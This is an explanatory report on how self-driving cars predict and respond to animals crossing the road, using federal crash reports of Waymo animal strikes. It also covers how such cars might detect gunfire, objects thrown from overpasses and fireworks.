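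Some animals run across the path of an approaching vehicle fairly often. Blank (2026), in *Why Do Goitered Gazelles Cross the Path of an Approaching Moving Object*, analysed 2,207 encounters with gazelles in Kazakhstan in the 1980s. The gazelles fled in 79.3% of them, stopped to watch in 7.4%, and crossed the path of the approaching car, scooter, bicycle or walker in 13.3%. Some ran alongside a vehicle first and then cut across only a few metres ahead. In about eight cases they crossed and then crossed back. They were more likely to cross in front of cars than in front of bicycles and walkers, but the cars were also faster, so the study can't separate the effect of speed from that of the type of vehicle. Traffic was very light and the animals were gazelles, so the results may not apply to deer or to busier roads, although other researchers have reported similar crossings by roe deer and elk.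 Running alongside first makes a crossing harder for a prediction system to anticipate, because an animal moving parallel to the road looks as if it will stay off it.

The State of Michigan's *Watch for deer all year* warns drivers that deer typically travel in single file, so one deer usually means more nearby. Software that predicts each animal's path separately will not account for this, and may let the car speed up as soon as the first deer has cleared the lane, when the second is most likely to enter it.

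Road Safety at Work's *Oh Deer! Driving Tips to Prevent Collisions with Wildlife* recommends sounding the horn at an animal standing still in the road, but warns that the noise may make an animal already crossing quickly stop in its tracks. Movement also differs between species. An expert interviewed for *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Yu and colleagues, 2025) said that kangaroos move unpredictably in bursts, while cassowaries tend to keep to set paths.

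### Models of a moving deer

The simplest models are rules. The warning system that Gupta and colleagues built for Indian roads raises an alert when an animal outside the lane is close to it in the image and moving towards it. This gives an earlier warning than waiting for the animal to enter the lane. But the rule misses a deer that is standing still or has just turned away, although either might bolt into the road a second later.

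Rahimpour, Fallahinia and colleagues (2023), in *FIR-based Future Trajectory Prediction in Nighttime Autonomous Driving*, trained a neural network to predict the paths of deer from thermal video. They argue that deer are harder to predict than pedestrians because deer move more suddenly, don't keep to established paths, and often have their legs hidden in grass. No public data existed for the task, so the team, mostly from Ford, recorded 26,127 thermal images on night drives in rural Michigan. The network predicts a deer's path from two seconds of video, using the animal's past positions, the movement of the pixels within its outline, and the whole scene, which may include obstacles in its way. The software also estimates how the car is about to move, since the camera moves with it.

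When the network predicted one second ahead, its average error in the deer's final position was 0.18, compared with 0.69 for a model that used only past positions. The network's error grew to 0.36 at two seconds and 0.52 at four. These units are normalised, so they allow comparison between models but don't translate into metres on the road. Rahimpour and colleagues doubt that the usual error measures reflect how well such a model would perform in practice. A one-metre error is harmless along the verge but can decide whether the car needs to stop if it crosses the edge of the lane.

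The need for two seconds of video also limits the method, because a car at 55 mph covers 49 metres in that time. If the car first sees the deer at 60 metres, it has to brake before the network has enough video to make a prediction. The method is more useful when the car sees the deer much earlier, which a thermal camera can make possible on an open road. Using a thermal camera, Blackwell and colleagues could easily pick out deer up to about 800 metres away.

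Lafayette College's *Project Catches Deer in the Headlights of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulator in which deer dart off at an angle to the way they were facing, run for a while, then turn and dart again. An algorithm modelled on natural selection adjusts the timing, angle and acceleration over successive generations of ten deer, with the aim of producing one that human drivers in the simulator almost always hit. Such a deer is useful for a car to practise against, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary deer will do.

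If the prediction is poor, the planner can instead allow for everywhere the deer could go, which is a much larger area than where it will probably go. A deer 5 metres from the lane can be in it within a second or so, so a car that planned this way would slow down for every deer near the road. NH Fish and Game asks roughly the same of drivers who see a moose. They should slow down, or stop if necessary, until they have passed it or it has left the road.

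### The cost of braking

Braking hard has a cost of its own, mainly the risk that the vehicle behind will run into the car. Let *p* be the probability that there really is an animal and that it will be in the car's path. Let *H* be the harm that hard braking would then prevent, and *R* the expected harm that hard braking causes whether the animal is there or not. Braking hard is the better choice if

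*p H* > *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R*/*H*

If *R* is a hundredth of *H*, the car should brake hard for anything with more than a 1% chance of being a real animal in its way. The required probability is close to zero when a moose is ahead and the road behind is empty. If a squirrel is ahead and a truck is close behind, *R* may be greater than *H*, in which case the car shouldn't brake hard even if the squirrel is certainly in its way. The car has rear-facing sensors, so it can estimate *R* at any moment, but a fixed braking threshold wouldn't use that information.

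Braking for a false alarm incurs *R* without preventing a collision. Rahimpour and colleagues note that automatic emergency braking must have a very low rate of false alarms, and their system filters its detections in stages. It detects deer, ignores those that seem to pose little risk, and predicts paths only for the rest. Each filter can also exclude a deer that is about to bolt, so the system repeats the process continuously.

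Gentle braking avoids much of this difficulty. At 2 metres per second squared, a car slows from 55 to 45 mph in about 50 metres, and a driver behind can easily match it. *R* is then so small that slowing down is justified even for a roadside shape that may not be an animal. But the car needs to detect the shape from far enough away to brake gently.

In December 2025, a car rear-ended a driverless Waymo that was braking for a dog in Phoenix. The crash happened at about 1 p.m. in clear weather, according to Waymo's federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025). The Waymo was in the second lane from the right when the dog entered the road from the right-hand kerb. The Waymo had begun to slow and move into the rightmost lane when the passenger car behind hit it. The report lists the Waymo's speed as 9 mph. The Waymo's passenger went to hospital with minor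 injuries, and the report does not mention any contact with the dog.

The south kerb is on the right of an eastbound road, so the Waymo was moving towards the side the dog had come from. This makes sense if the dog kept going, because the car would pass behind it, but the car could have hit the dog if it had turned back. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) lists the crash among four in which fault was mixed or unclear, and suggests that the Waymo may have braked suddenly and surprised the other driver. Waymo's report gives neither the deceleration nor the gap between the cars, and both affect whether the second car could have stopped in time. If two cars at 25 mph brake equally hard and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car needs a gap of about 17 metres. Traffic law generally expects the driver behind to leave enough room, but that did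 not protect the passenger.

Most cars that brake for a dog don't get hit, so one bad outcome doesn't show that braking was the wrong choice. Serious crashes in which a car brakes suddenly and is hit from behind seem to be uncommon. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, in what was probably more than 100 million miles of driving. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In half of those, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, so sudden braking is an unlikely cause. In a couple of other cases, the Waymo may have braked for nothing, including one where it stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. The list leaves out harmless false stops, so it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

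### Deer, moose and the steering wheel

A car can also steer around the animal. Moving sideways takes about the same time at any speed, but braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 1.4 seconds to move over by 2 metres and straighten up. At 25 mph it travels 16 metres in that time, compared with 9 metres to brake to a halt, so braking is better. At 55 mph it travels 35 metres, compared with 43 metres to brake to a halt. Swerving therefore seems most useful at high speed, but that is also when losing control or hitting something else does the most damage.

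The standard advice to human drivers is not to swerve for a deer. AAA tells them to brake firmly and stay in their lane, and the State of Michigan's leaflet reads "Do not veer!" Swerving can take the car off the road. In Safety+Health's *Steer clear of deer*, a Michigan police officer says that most of the deaths she sees happen when a driver leaves the road and overturns or hits something solid, such as a tree. The animal may also run into the driver's new path. According to the Canada Safety Council, one in three fatal wildlife collisions in a national data set resulted directly from an abrupt change of direction. This supports the advice but doesn't prove it, because the data leave out drivers who swerved and hit nothing.

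Many people make an exception for moose. NH Fish and Game explains that the average moose weighs about 1,000 pounds and stands 6 feet tall at the shoulder, so a car hits its legs and the bulk of its body falls on the windscreen and roof. Berezow's *Hitting Moose with Your Car Is 13 Times Deadlier than Hitting Deer* summarises a study of crashes in Maine from 2003 to 2017, in which 26 of 7,035 collisions with moose killed at least one person, compared with 10 of 50,281 collisions with deer. After allowing for differences related to speed, a collision with a moose was 13 times as likely as one with a deer to kill someone in the car. *Trends and Characteristics of Human Casualties in Wildlife–Vehicle Accidents in Lithuania, 2002–2022* reports that moose accounted for two-thirds of the deaths in wildlife crashes.

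The Maine figures also give a rough idea of how safe a swerve would have to be. About one deer collision in 5,000 was fatal, so a swerve to avoid a deer would need a lower risk of death than that. At highway speed beside a row of trees, the risk is almost certainly higher. About one moose collision in 270 was fatal, and a swerve onto a wide, empty shoulder could plausibly be safer than that, though a swerve into oncoming traffic could not. The comparison is crude because it counts only deaths and mixes collisions at all speeds, including many in which the driver had already braked.

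Official advice on moose is divided, perhaps for this reason. In British Columbia, wildlifecollisions.ca's *Safety tips* recommends "your brakes, not your wheel" for deer but tells drivers to consider swerving if they would otherwise hit a moose. MaineDOT makes no exception for moose. It tells drivers who can't avoid an animal to brake, steer straight and aim for its tail end, then ease off the brakes just before impact so that the front of the car rises. The agency says this can make the animal less likely to hit the windscreen and may give the car a better chance of missing it.

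Agencies wrote this advice for human drivers, and an automated car has some advantages over them. It can check the next lane and the shoulder while watching the animal, and it can calculate whether the tyres have enough grip to steer while braking. Changing into a lane that the car knows is empty is much safer than a panicked swerve. When the Waymo in Phoenix tried to change lanes, the danger came from behind. A car can brake for a large solid object without identifying it, but it should be readier to leave its lane for a moose than for a deer. Even then it may not need to identify the species, since lidar can measure how high the animal's body is off the ground.

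### How much should the animal count?

So far *H* has mostly meant harm to people, but the animal can suffer too, and someone has to decide how much its suffering adds to *H*. Germany's transport minister appointed lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car industry executives to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which drew up ethical rules for automated driving. When danger is unavoidable, its rules require cars to accept damage to animals or property if this can prevent injury to a person. According to Engineering News' *What's right and what's wrong in a world where machines drive us*, the commission also preferred damage to property over injury to highly developed animals. A car should therefore hit a fence rather than a horse if nobody would be hurt.

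Cars very rarely have to choose between hitting a child and hitting a dog, where few people would dispute that the child should be spared. They much more often have to weigh a near-certain injury to an animal against a small chance of injury to a person, as the Waymo did in Phoenix. If people take absolute priority, a car should never brake hard for a dog when another car is close behind, because any extra risk to a person outweighs any harm to an animal. If people merely count for much more than animals, the car should brake when the risk to people is small enough. The commission's rule doesn't settle this, because it concerns injuries that a car can prevent by hitting the animal and sets no threshold for remote risks. The commission does ask for cars that drive defensively, so that such conflicts arise less often.

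Tran and colleagues argue that designers should stop treating animals as just obstacles. They reviewed 45 publications, 39 online videos and 11 Reddit discussions, and interviewed eight experts. According to one argument they collected, software can learn a bias against animals from its training data, and so harm them even when nobody has decided that it should. One expert contrasted the billions of humans with species that have only a few hundred members left, and asked whose life was more important. Ranking animals by rarity would put a cassowary above a deer and far above a pet dog, which is probably the reverse of how most drivers feel. Another expert admitted to valuing a dog above a spider because the dog was cuddly. A third warned that anyone who ranks species should be clear "that that's not science".

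The strongest objection to giving animals more weight is that the risk falls on riders and other road users, who haven't agreed to bear it. The reply is that animals face a far larger risk from cars and can't consent to it. Only nine of the 45 publications directly studied how animals and machines interact, so the case for giving animals more weight rests mainly on moral argument rather than measurements of how many animals a change would save.

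The interests of riders and animals can often align when the animal is a deer or moose, because a slower car protects both. Driving 10 miles at 45 mph instead of 55 adds about two and a half minutes. A hedgehog or a cat poses almost no danger to the riders, so slowing down for it benefits only the animal, while the riders lose time.

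## What has happened when driverless cars met animals?

Most of the animals in the crash records of American driverless taxis are cats and dogs. The records come from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, which has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes since 2021 under its Standing General Order. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, describes these reports as the only national data on self-driving vehicle crashes. NHTSA set up the reporting to find defects, so the data have large gaps on how the cars respond to animals.

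### What a company has to report

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The operator of a driverless car must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leaves a vehicle needing a tow or involves a "vulnerable road user". That term covers only people, so a dog doesn't count as one. Less serious crashes that damage property go into a monthly report, and most animal strikes are reported there.

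Before June 2025, operators had to report property damage of any amount. An amendment then set a threshold of $1,000, but a company must still report a crash below that amount if its car was the only vehicle involved or if its car hit another vehicle. NHTSA mainly wanted to filter out crashes in which another driver bumps a stationary automated car. A taxi that runs over a cat is normally the only vehicle involved, so the amendment probably kept few animal strikes out of the record.

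Strikes are more likely to be missing because nobody noticed them. A company has to report a crash only after receiving notice of it, and hitting a small animal barely slows a car. A 2.2-tonne car that hits a 10 kg dog at 20 mph loses about 0.1 mph. Waymo (2025) judged that three of its own collisions with small animals had each changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph. The company may then depend on someone else to tell it about the injury, and a stray cat or a raccoon has no owner to do so. In a 2025 case reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks driverless fleets, a test vehicle from Amazon's taxi company Zoox made contact with a dog. The owner mentioned no injuries, nobody called the police, and the operator drove away. Zoox later received an email alleging abrasions and a possible cracked rib.

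Reporting rules are looser for driver assistance. A maker must report a Level 2 crash only if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a person struck outside a car, so a collision like the Tesla's with a deer in 2024 could go unreported. NHTSA has also declined to collect reports of near-misses, so its data leave out the times a driverless taxi stops in time for an animal.

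### Counting the animals

The No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* counted at least 14 collisions between Waymos and animals, and five deaths, between mid-2021 and the end of November 2025. NHTSA's analysis, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), offers only a rough check because it puts pedestrians and animals in the same category. Of the 1,493 crashes it sorted from July 2021 to June 2025, 21 were in that category, all involving light vehicles.

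The individual reports are more useful. The copies indexed in Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* include at least 20 separate animal strikes by Waymos from April 2022 to June 2026, 16 of them before the end of 2025. At least 16 of the 20 animals were cats, dogs or what the reports call "domestic animals". The advocacy group's count of collisions was therefore about right, though slightly low. Zoox, Tesla and another operator, Avride, each have at least one report of a collision with an animal. Platform Aeronaut lists the Tesla robotaxi as stopped at an intersection. These totals are minimums because the site includes only reports that match vehicles in the fleets it tracks.

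Searching for the word "animal" would give a different total. Platform Aeronaut has a second report of a dog's death in May 2023, filed by a contractor, Transdev. The report of the Phoenix crash, in which a car rear-ended a Waymo braking for a dog, also mentions an animal but no contact with it. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes a pile-up in San Francisco that killed a person and a domestic animal. An empty Waymo was involved but wasn't responsible.

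Deaths are harder to check, because the injury field in these reports doesn't cover animals. The report on the cat KitKat reads "No Injured Reported", and the cat's death appears only in the written account. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must update a report when it learns something new but doesn't have to look for new information. A dog that died at a vet's the next day could therefore remain in the data as injured. The group's figure of five deaths is plausible but may be too low.

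### Four collisions

On 21 May 2023, a Waymo with a test driver aboard killed a small dog in San Francisco. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-5762* lists the speed as 23 mph. According to the company's account in Guzman (2023), *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*, the dog ran out from behind a parked vehicle, the test driver couldn't see it, and the system identified it correctly but could not avoid it. Waymo then simulated the crash with a model of an always-attentive human driver and concluded that the collision was unavoidable. With a half-second delay and firm braking, a car at 23 mph needs about 13 metres to stop, so the conclusion is believable if the dog appeared closer than that. But Guzman's article does not give the distance, and both the simulation and the model were Waymo's own.

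In October 2025, a Waymo hit and killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. The car had stopped at the kerb at 11:40 p.m. to pick up passengers. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), the cat sat down partly under the car's front right corner. A woman crouched near the front of the car and appeared to reach for the cat, which moved further underneath. She stepped back onto the pavement, and the car pulled away. Its rear right tyre hit the cat at a listed speed of 5 mph.

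Waymo described the cat's movements in detail but did not say whether its software detected the cat at the time or staff worked out the movements from recordings afterwards. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* argued that a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. A driver couldn't have seen beneath the car either, and might have missed a cat at the far corner. But a woman crouching by the bumper and reaching under it is a strong hint of a problem, and most drivers would at least have asked her what she was doing.

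On 30 November 2025, a Waymo carrying a family hit a small dog in San Francisco at about 8 p.m. The federal report that fits the time and place, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13270* (2025), lists a speed of 20 mph. It places the animal in the car's lane but does not mention where it came from, whether the software detected it or whether the car slowed. According to Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco*, a passenger wrote on Reddit that a crowd was gathering and that they had called the police and were trying to reach customer support. Waymo called to check on the riders and told them it was sending staff to look for the owner and offer veterinary help.

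A Waymo hit a deer in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, at 1:03 a.m. one night in May, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15249* (2026). The deer ran into the car's lane from the right, and the front right side of the car hit it. The report lists a speed of 48 mph and no injuries, although the passenger was not wearing a seat belt. The car needed a tow.

A car at 48 mph needs about 44 metres to stop if it starts braking after half a second. Waymo's report doesn't give the deer's distance and mentions no braking. By contrast, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13663* describes a Waymo slowing for a raccoon in Texas in January 2026, at a listed speed of 49 mph, and its *Report 30270-15002* (2026) describes another slowing for a domestic animal in Los Angeles. The car in Burlingame may have had no time to brake, or whoever wrote the account may have left the braking out. Hard braking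 can also injure an unbelted passenger like the one in that car, which matters when choosing between braking and hitting the animal.

### Cover, concealment and the minutes afterwards

At least six of the 20 animals came out from behind or between vehicles. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11840* (2025) describes an animal, apparently a cat, that came out from behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street in Austin. The Waymo's listed speed was 26 mph. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9822*, an animal in Tempe crossed through a gap in stopped traffic as a Waymo passed in the next lane.

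Driving more slowly past parked cars would help more than better recognition when the sensors can't see an animal until the last moment. Slowing from 26 to 16 mph cuts the stopping distance from about 15 metres to 7. But a lower speed doesn't always prevent a collision. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15403* (2026) describes one in San Francisco in June 2026, when a dog came out from between two parked cars. The Waymo, whose listed speed was 16 mph, slowed and steered left, but the dog kept going and hit the car's front right side.

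KitKat's death calls for a different remedy, because the car was stationary and didn't have to react quickly. If the software stops tracking an animal once it passes out of view, the car will treat the road as clear. The software should instead treat a cat as still under the car until it is seen coming out. Waiting would have delayed the passengers by a minute or two, and contacting remote assistance might have established whether the cat was still there.

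The car also has to respond properly after an impact. The passenger in the November collision doubted that a human driver would have avoided the dog, but thought that one would have reacted differently to a bump followed by screaming. The federal report does not record whether the car stopped by itself. Moving off too soon after the June 2026 collision could have injured the dog again, because its leash was caught under the front right tyre. Since a small animal barely changes the car's speed, a system that relies on the jolt to detect an impact could miss it. Microphones, cameras and a quick way for riders to reach staff would help.

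Two other collisions, in which neither dog darted out, raise more doubt about what the cars detect. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9569* describes a Waymo that hit a dog lying motionless in its lane in Phoenix in December 2024, at a listed speed of 30 mph. Two months earlier, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9177* says, another Waymo hit a small dog in San Francisco that a vehicle ahead had apparently already struck. The vehicle ahead may have hidden the dog in San Francisco, and a dog lying flat is a low target for any sensor. Or the software may have detected something and classified it as harmless debris. Waymo's recordings would probably show which happened.

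### What San Francisco wanted done

KitKat's death led to demonstrations against Waymo. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars could operate in their area, arguing that a human driver can be held accountable. The city's transport agencies had already asked in 2023 for more openness about how the taxis were operating, as Guzman reported.

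The No Kill Advocacy Center asked for a law requiring automated vehicles to brake for cats and other small animals. It argued that current systems protect only cars and their occupants. The reports of Waymos slowing for a raccoon and for pets suggest otherwise, although they don't show how much priority the cars give animals. A duty to brake would not have helped KitKat, who was under a stationary car. A duty to check for animals before moving off and to stop after hitting one would address more of what went wrong in San Francisco. So would a requirement to record whether the car detected the animal, when it braked and whether the animal survived.

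### How often does it happen?

The federal reports alone aren't enough to calculate a rate of animal strikes, because companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Data* (2026), a newspaper article on the company's figures, gives 68.6 million miles in Phoenix and 53.5 million in San Francisco up to the end of 2025. The known reports from those two areas include 12 animal strikes in that time. At least two happened with a test driver aboard, so they don't count towards a rate based on Waymo's published miles, which cover only driverless travel. That leaves at most 10 known strikes in about 122 million miles, or one for every 12 million.

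With only 10 events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 25 million miles to one per 7 million miles through chance alone. Any unnoticed strikes would make it higher, possibly much higher.

A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers would need the number of cats and dogs that human drivers hit on the same streets at the same hours, and no official count exists. Even the national records of fatal crashes don't identify the species of animal, as IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) notes. Americans make about one animal claim on their car insurance for every two million miles they drive, which is about six times Waymo's rate of strikes. But most of those claims involve deer, while all 10 of Waymo's strikes involved pets in or around a city. A driver who runs over a cat seldom damages the car enough to claim, and may not stop.

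### Deer, freeways and trucks

People driving 122 million miles with the average American's exposure to wildlife would make about 60 animal claims, roughly 40 of them for deer. None of the 10 Waymo strikes in Phoenix and San Francisco involved a deer, but the cars were mostly in places where deer are scarce, so the software can't be credited with avoiding 40 deer. City streets also have lighting and lower speed limits, so driving a hundred million miles on them barely tests how well a car would cope with a deer on a dark country road.

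Operators can also reduce the risk of hitting animals by limiting their hours. In October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. When asked why it couldn't run later, Elon Musk said the company was trying to avoid pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", the Los Angeles Times reported. His answer suggests that Tesla considers the problem unsolved. If the cars hit few animals, that could be partly because they don't run late at night.

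Freeway driving at night should produce better evidence about large animals, but driverless cars have done little of it. Platform Aeronaut lists one report, filed in June 2024, of a Waymo that hit an animal on a highway at 11:16 p.m. with a test driver aboard. According to Understanding AI, Waymo was still testing freeway driving in October 2025 and had not extended it to all its cars. *Data* reports that the company paused freeway service in May 2026 to fix problems around construction sites.

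Driverless trucks travel long distances between cities, through areas where deer are more common. Wiacek found only 37 reported crashes of heavy automated vehicles up to June 2025 and did not list how many involved animals. Platform Aeronaut's index focuses on robotaxi fleets, so it may not include trucks. Neither source describes a driverless truck hitting a deer, moose or cow, but such a collision could easily have happened without appearing in either.

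## What can a car notice of gunfire or an object thrown from an overpass?

A deer may be in view for several seconds before it reaches the car's path, but a rifle bullet travels at about 900 metres per second. It covers 90 metres between scans of a lidar that scans ten times a second, and 30 metres between pictures from a camera that takes 30 a second. The bullet is also probably small enough to pass between the lidar's beams. It is less than a centimetre across, and beams 0.2° apart are about 10 centimetres from each other at a range of 30 metres.

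The car can therefore detect only the signs of a shot, which may include a person with a gun beforehand, the flash and bang, and damage afterwards. The flash and bang are of little use against the first bullet. If someone fires from 100 metres away, the bullet arrives after about 0.11 seconds and the bang after 0.29. The flash reaches the cameras almost at once, but it lasts only a few thousandths of a second and can fall between two exposures. Even a perfect detector would give the car only a tenth of a second's warning, and at 65 mph the car moves about 3 metres in that time whether or not it brakes. It might still recognise the first shot and respond before the next.

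### About a second for a falling object

An object dropped from a bridge is much slower. Ignoring air resistance, it falls a height *h* in a time

*t* = √(2*h*/*g*)

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall of 6 metres takes 1.1 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 32 metres. A lidar makes about 11 scans in that time, but the early ones contain very little. With the same beam spacing as in the deer example, a brick 20 centimetres wide and 10 high reflects about one beam at 30 metres. At 10 metres it reflects about eight, but by then it is a third of a second from impact. The sensors also have to cover the space above the road, and the software has to decide that the object isn't a bird or a plastic bag.

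If the car does all this and its brakes act half a second after the object starts to fall, it has 0.6 seconds left. Firm braking in that time slows it to about 55 mph and leaves it 1.3 metres short of where it would have been. Steering would move it about 0.7 metres sideways. Neither reliably avoids the object, though 1.3 metres could be enough for the object to hit the bonnet instead of the windscreen, or the windscreen instead of the roof. Braking also softens the impact, because most of the impact speed comes from the car. Slowing by 10 mph removes about a quarter of the energy.

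According to Ohio House's *Shocking moment caught on car dashcam*, a driver on the Ohio Turnpike had enough warning to steer towards the left lane when a board flew off a truck, but the board still came through her windscreen and landed between the people inside.

### What human drivers noticed

Drivers under attack often don't realise it. Investigators linked 24 shootings around Columbus, Ohio, in 2003 and 2004, one of which killed a car passenger. Associated Press' *Timeline* (2015) lists at least four drivers who found the damage only later. One took her tyre for repair and learned that a bullet had hit it, and another heard a thud on the freeway and found the hole at home.

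A few people did see someone. One man, whose windscreen had cracked, remembered a person standing in the shadows on an overpass. Another driver told the jury that she saw a man fire at her car, according to WOSU's *Woman Testifies She Saw Highway Shooter Shoot At Her* (2005). In the 24th shooting, the gunman stood in plain view on an overpass and then drove away among the other cars, according to The Battalion's *Latest shot fired on Ohio highway linked to series of shootings*.

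On 7 September 2024, a man fired at traffic on Interstate 75 in Kentucky. The sheriff's department counted nine vehicles hit and five people seriously injured, WEKU (2024) reported, although Good Morning America gave the number of vehicles as 12. The drivers responded in different ways:

- Rebecca Puryear was doing 80 mph when she heard a noise and asked her husband what it was. A bullet then hit her arm. She began to pull over, but he told her to keep driving, and she stopped about a mile further on, according to Lexington Herald-Leader's *Victim describes I-75 shooting in Kentucky. ‘This man was out to kill.’* (2024).
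- Janet Booth felt the third or fourth shot hit her leg and pulled over straight away. Several other vehicles stopped too. WTHR's *'I was at peace throughout the whole thing'* reports that a wounded firefighter came to help her and warned her that the man was still shooting.
- Christina DiNoto heard something like an explosion and saw the vehicle next to her pull over. She drove on and found the damage to her car when she stopped in Knoxville, Tennessee, WBIR reported.

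Bangs are also ambiguous. In Colorado in 2023, someone hit a man's car with a rock, and he heard what sounded to him like a shotgun. He pulled over, blamed the wind for the damage and drove on home (Shapiro, 2023, *Colorado rock-throwing victim speaks out as police search for suspect*). *Block smashes through man's windshield on Atlanta's Downtown Connector* (FOX 5 Atlanta) reports that a rubber wheel block smashed a driver's windscreen near a bridge, and he could not tell police where it had come from. An automated car that failed to recognise an attack would often do no worse than these drivers.

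### Cues that a car could use

The earliest cue is a person on the bridge. In Virginia in September 2026, a passenger saw two figures above the highway at about the time a lump of rock or concrete hit her family's car, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Who Threw Concrete at a Family Car on a Virginia Highway?* (2026), which relays another outlet's report. An automated car can probably detect people on a bridge, but their presence is a very poor warning. Suppose that one in a million of them means to throw something, and that software recognises 99% of those people while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. The software would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. These numbers are invented, but the true proportion of throwers must be tiny. A car could still take a precaution that barely affects the trip, such as moving early into an empty lane that doesn't pass directly under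 the person.

*Mobile gunshot detection* (Hermann, Kleve and colleagues, 2018), a patent that Ford applied for in 2013, describes how ordinary cars could recognise and locate a gunshot. When a car's microphones pick up a bang, its computer checks whether other sensors, such as those for acceleration or air pressure, registered something at the same moment. The computer also rules out innocent causes. For instance, a vibration can't be engine knock if the engine is off. Several cars then send their detection times to a server, which estimates the gunman's position from the differences. The server can call the police and send nearby cars a route out of the area. The patent suggests time stamps accurate to about 10 milliseconds. Sound travels 3.4 metres in that time, and echoes between buildings would add to the error.

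*Using classified sounds and localized sound sources to operate an autonomous vehicle*, another patent, describes a car that uses the type and source of a sound to plan its driving. Nvidia applied for a patent on microphones that identify emergency vehicles, according to IoT World Today's *Nvidia Files Patent to Help Self-Driving Cars Detect Emergency Vehicles* (2022). A Mother Jones columnist (2018) mocked the worry that someone might shoot at a driverless car, and argued that makers had already thought of any problem that occurs easily to an outsider. Ford's patent application, filed more than four years earlier, supports his argument. But companies patent many things they never build, and none of these documents shows that a taxi now on the road recognises gunfire.

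Damage is another cue, but a car may miss it too. A 4-gram bullet at 900 metres per second changes the speed of a 2.2-tonne car by less than 0.01 mph, so a sensor designed to detect the jolt of a crash would not respond. A flat tyre or a dead camera is easier to detect, though the car would register the fault but not its cause. Cabin microphones or cameras could pick up breaking glass if the maker had trained the software to recognise it.

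An automated car may also get clues from other vehicles, since it would detect several of them braking or pulling over at once. It would probably slow down or stop behind them, as it would for an ordinary crash, and that could leave it within a gunman's range. People can also deliberately interfere with a car's sensors, which would make all these cues less reliable.

### A shooting and two fireworks

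There may be no published test of a driverless car under fire, so the evidence comes from a few incidents. At about 11:30 p.m. on 22 June 2025, a gunman walked up to a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, fired several shots into it and fled, according to CBS News' *2 juveniles wounded during shooting involving Waymo in Santa Monica*. He wounded two young passengers, who had argued with him earlier, one in the arm and the other in the torso. Waymo said that the car had stopped at an intersection. KABC's *2 juveniles hurt after suspect fires multiple shots at Waymo* (2025) describes three bullet holes in the passenger window. The attack was apparently the first to injure a Waymo's passengers, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica shooting is the latest violent incident involving Waymo’s vehicles*.

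None of these outlets reported how the car responded. Its sensors almost certainly detected the man running up to it, but people often run up to taxis, usually because they want a ride, and the car had no way to detect the argument that the riders knew about. A Waymo also stays still when someone is very close, according to Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers*, so even a car that detected the danger might not have driven away.

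A lit firework gives a car much more warning than a bullet does. On 4 July 2026, a Waymo with passengers was approaching a four-way stop in San Francisco where a man was setting off a firework in the middle of the road. The car drove over the firework as it exploded. WSOC-TV's *Waymo cars drive over lit fireworks on July 4, company investigates* (2026) describes a video of the incident and reports Waymo's statement that the incident caused no injuries or damage. A passenger said the car didn't appear to slow down or react, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July Incidents* (2026). A second Waymo, with nobody inside, drove over a small firework that evening and caught fire.

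The first car's software may have failed to detect the firework, or it may have classified it as debris small enough to drive over. Either way, the car evidently didn't stop for a bright, noisy hazard with a person beside it. The incident gives a reason to doubt that the cars treat flashes and bangs as signs of danger, although a firework in the road isn't an attack and one video can't show how often this happens.

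Police in Denver believe one man threw eggs at Waymos about 30 times, starting in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. They have pictures of him and have identified his car. Cameras can help find an attacker afterwards, but Stumpf does not describe how the taxis drove when the eggs hit them.

### Guns inside the car

Waymo has detected some weapons inside its cars. In July 2026, police in San Mateo, California, stopped two 15-year-olds in a Waymo after a call about someone firing a gun from a moving vehicle. The guns were toys. Police said the company's systems had detected the behaviour, and that the company then disabled the car and contacted them, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*. On 4 September, Waymo pulled over a car in San Francisco because of a firearm and alerted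 the emergency services. *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026) reports that officers found a homemade AR-style rifle and arrested both young riders.

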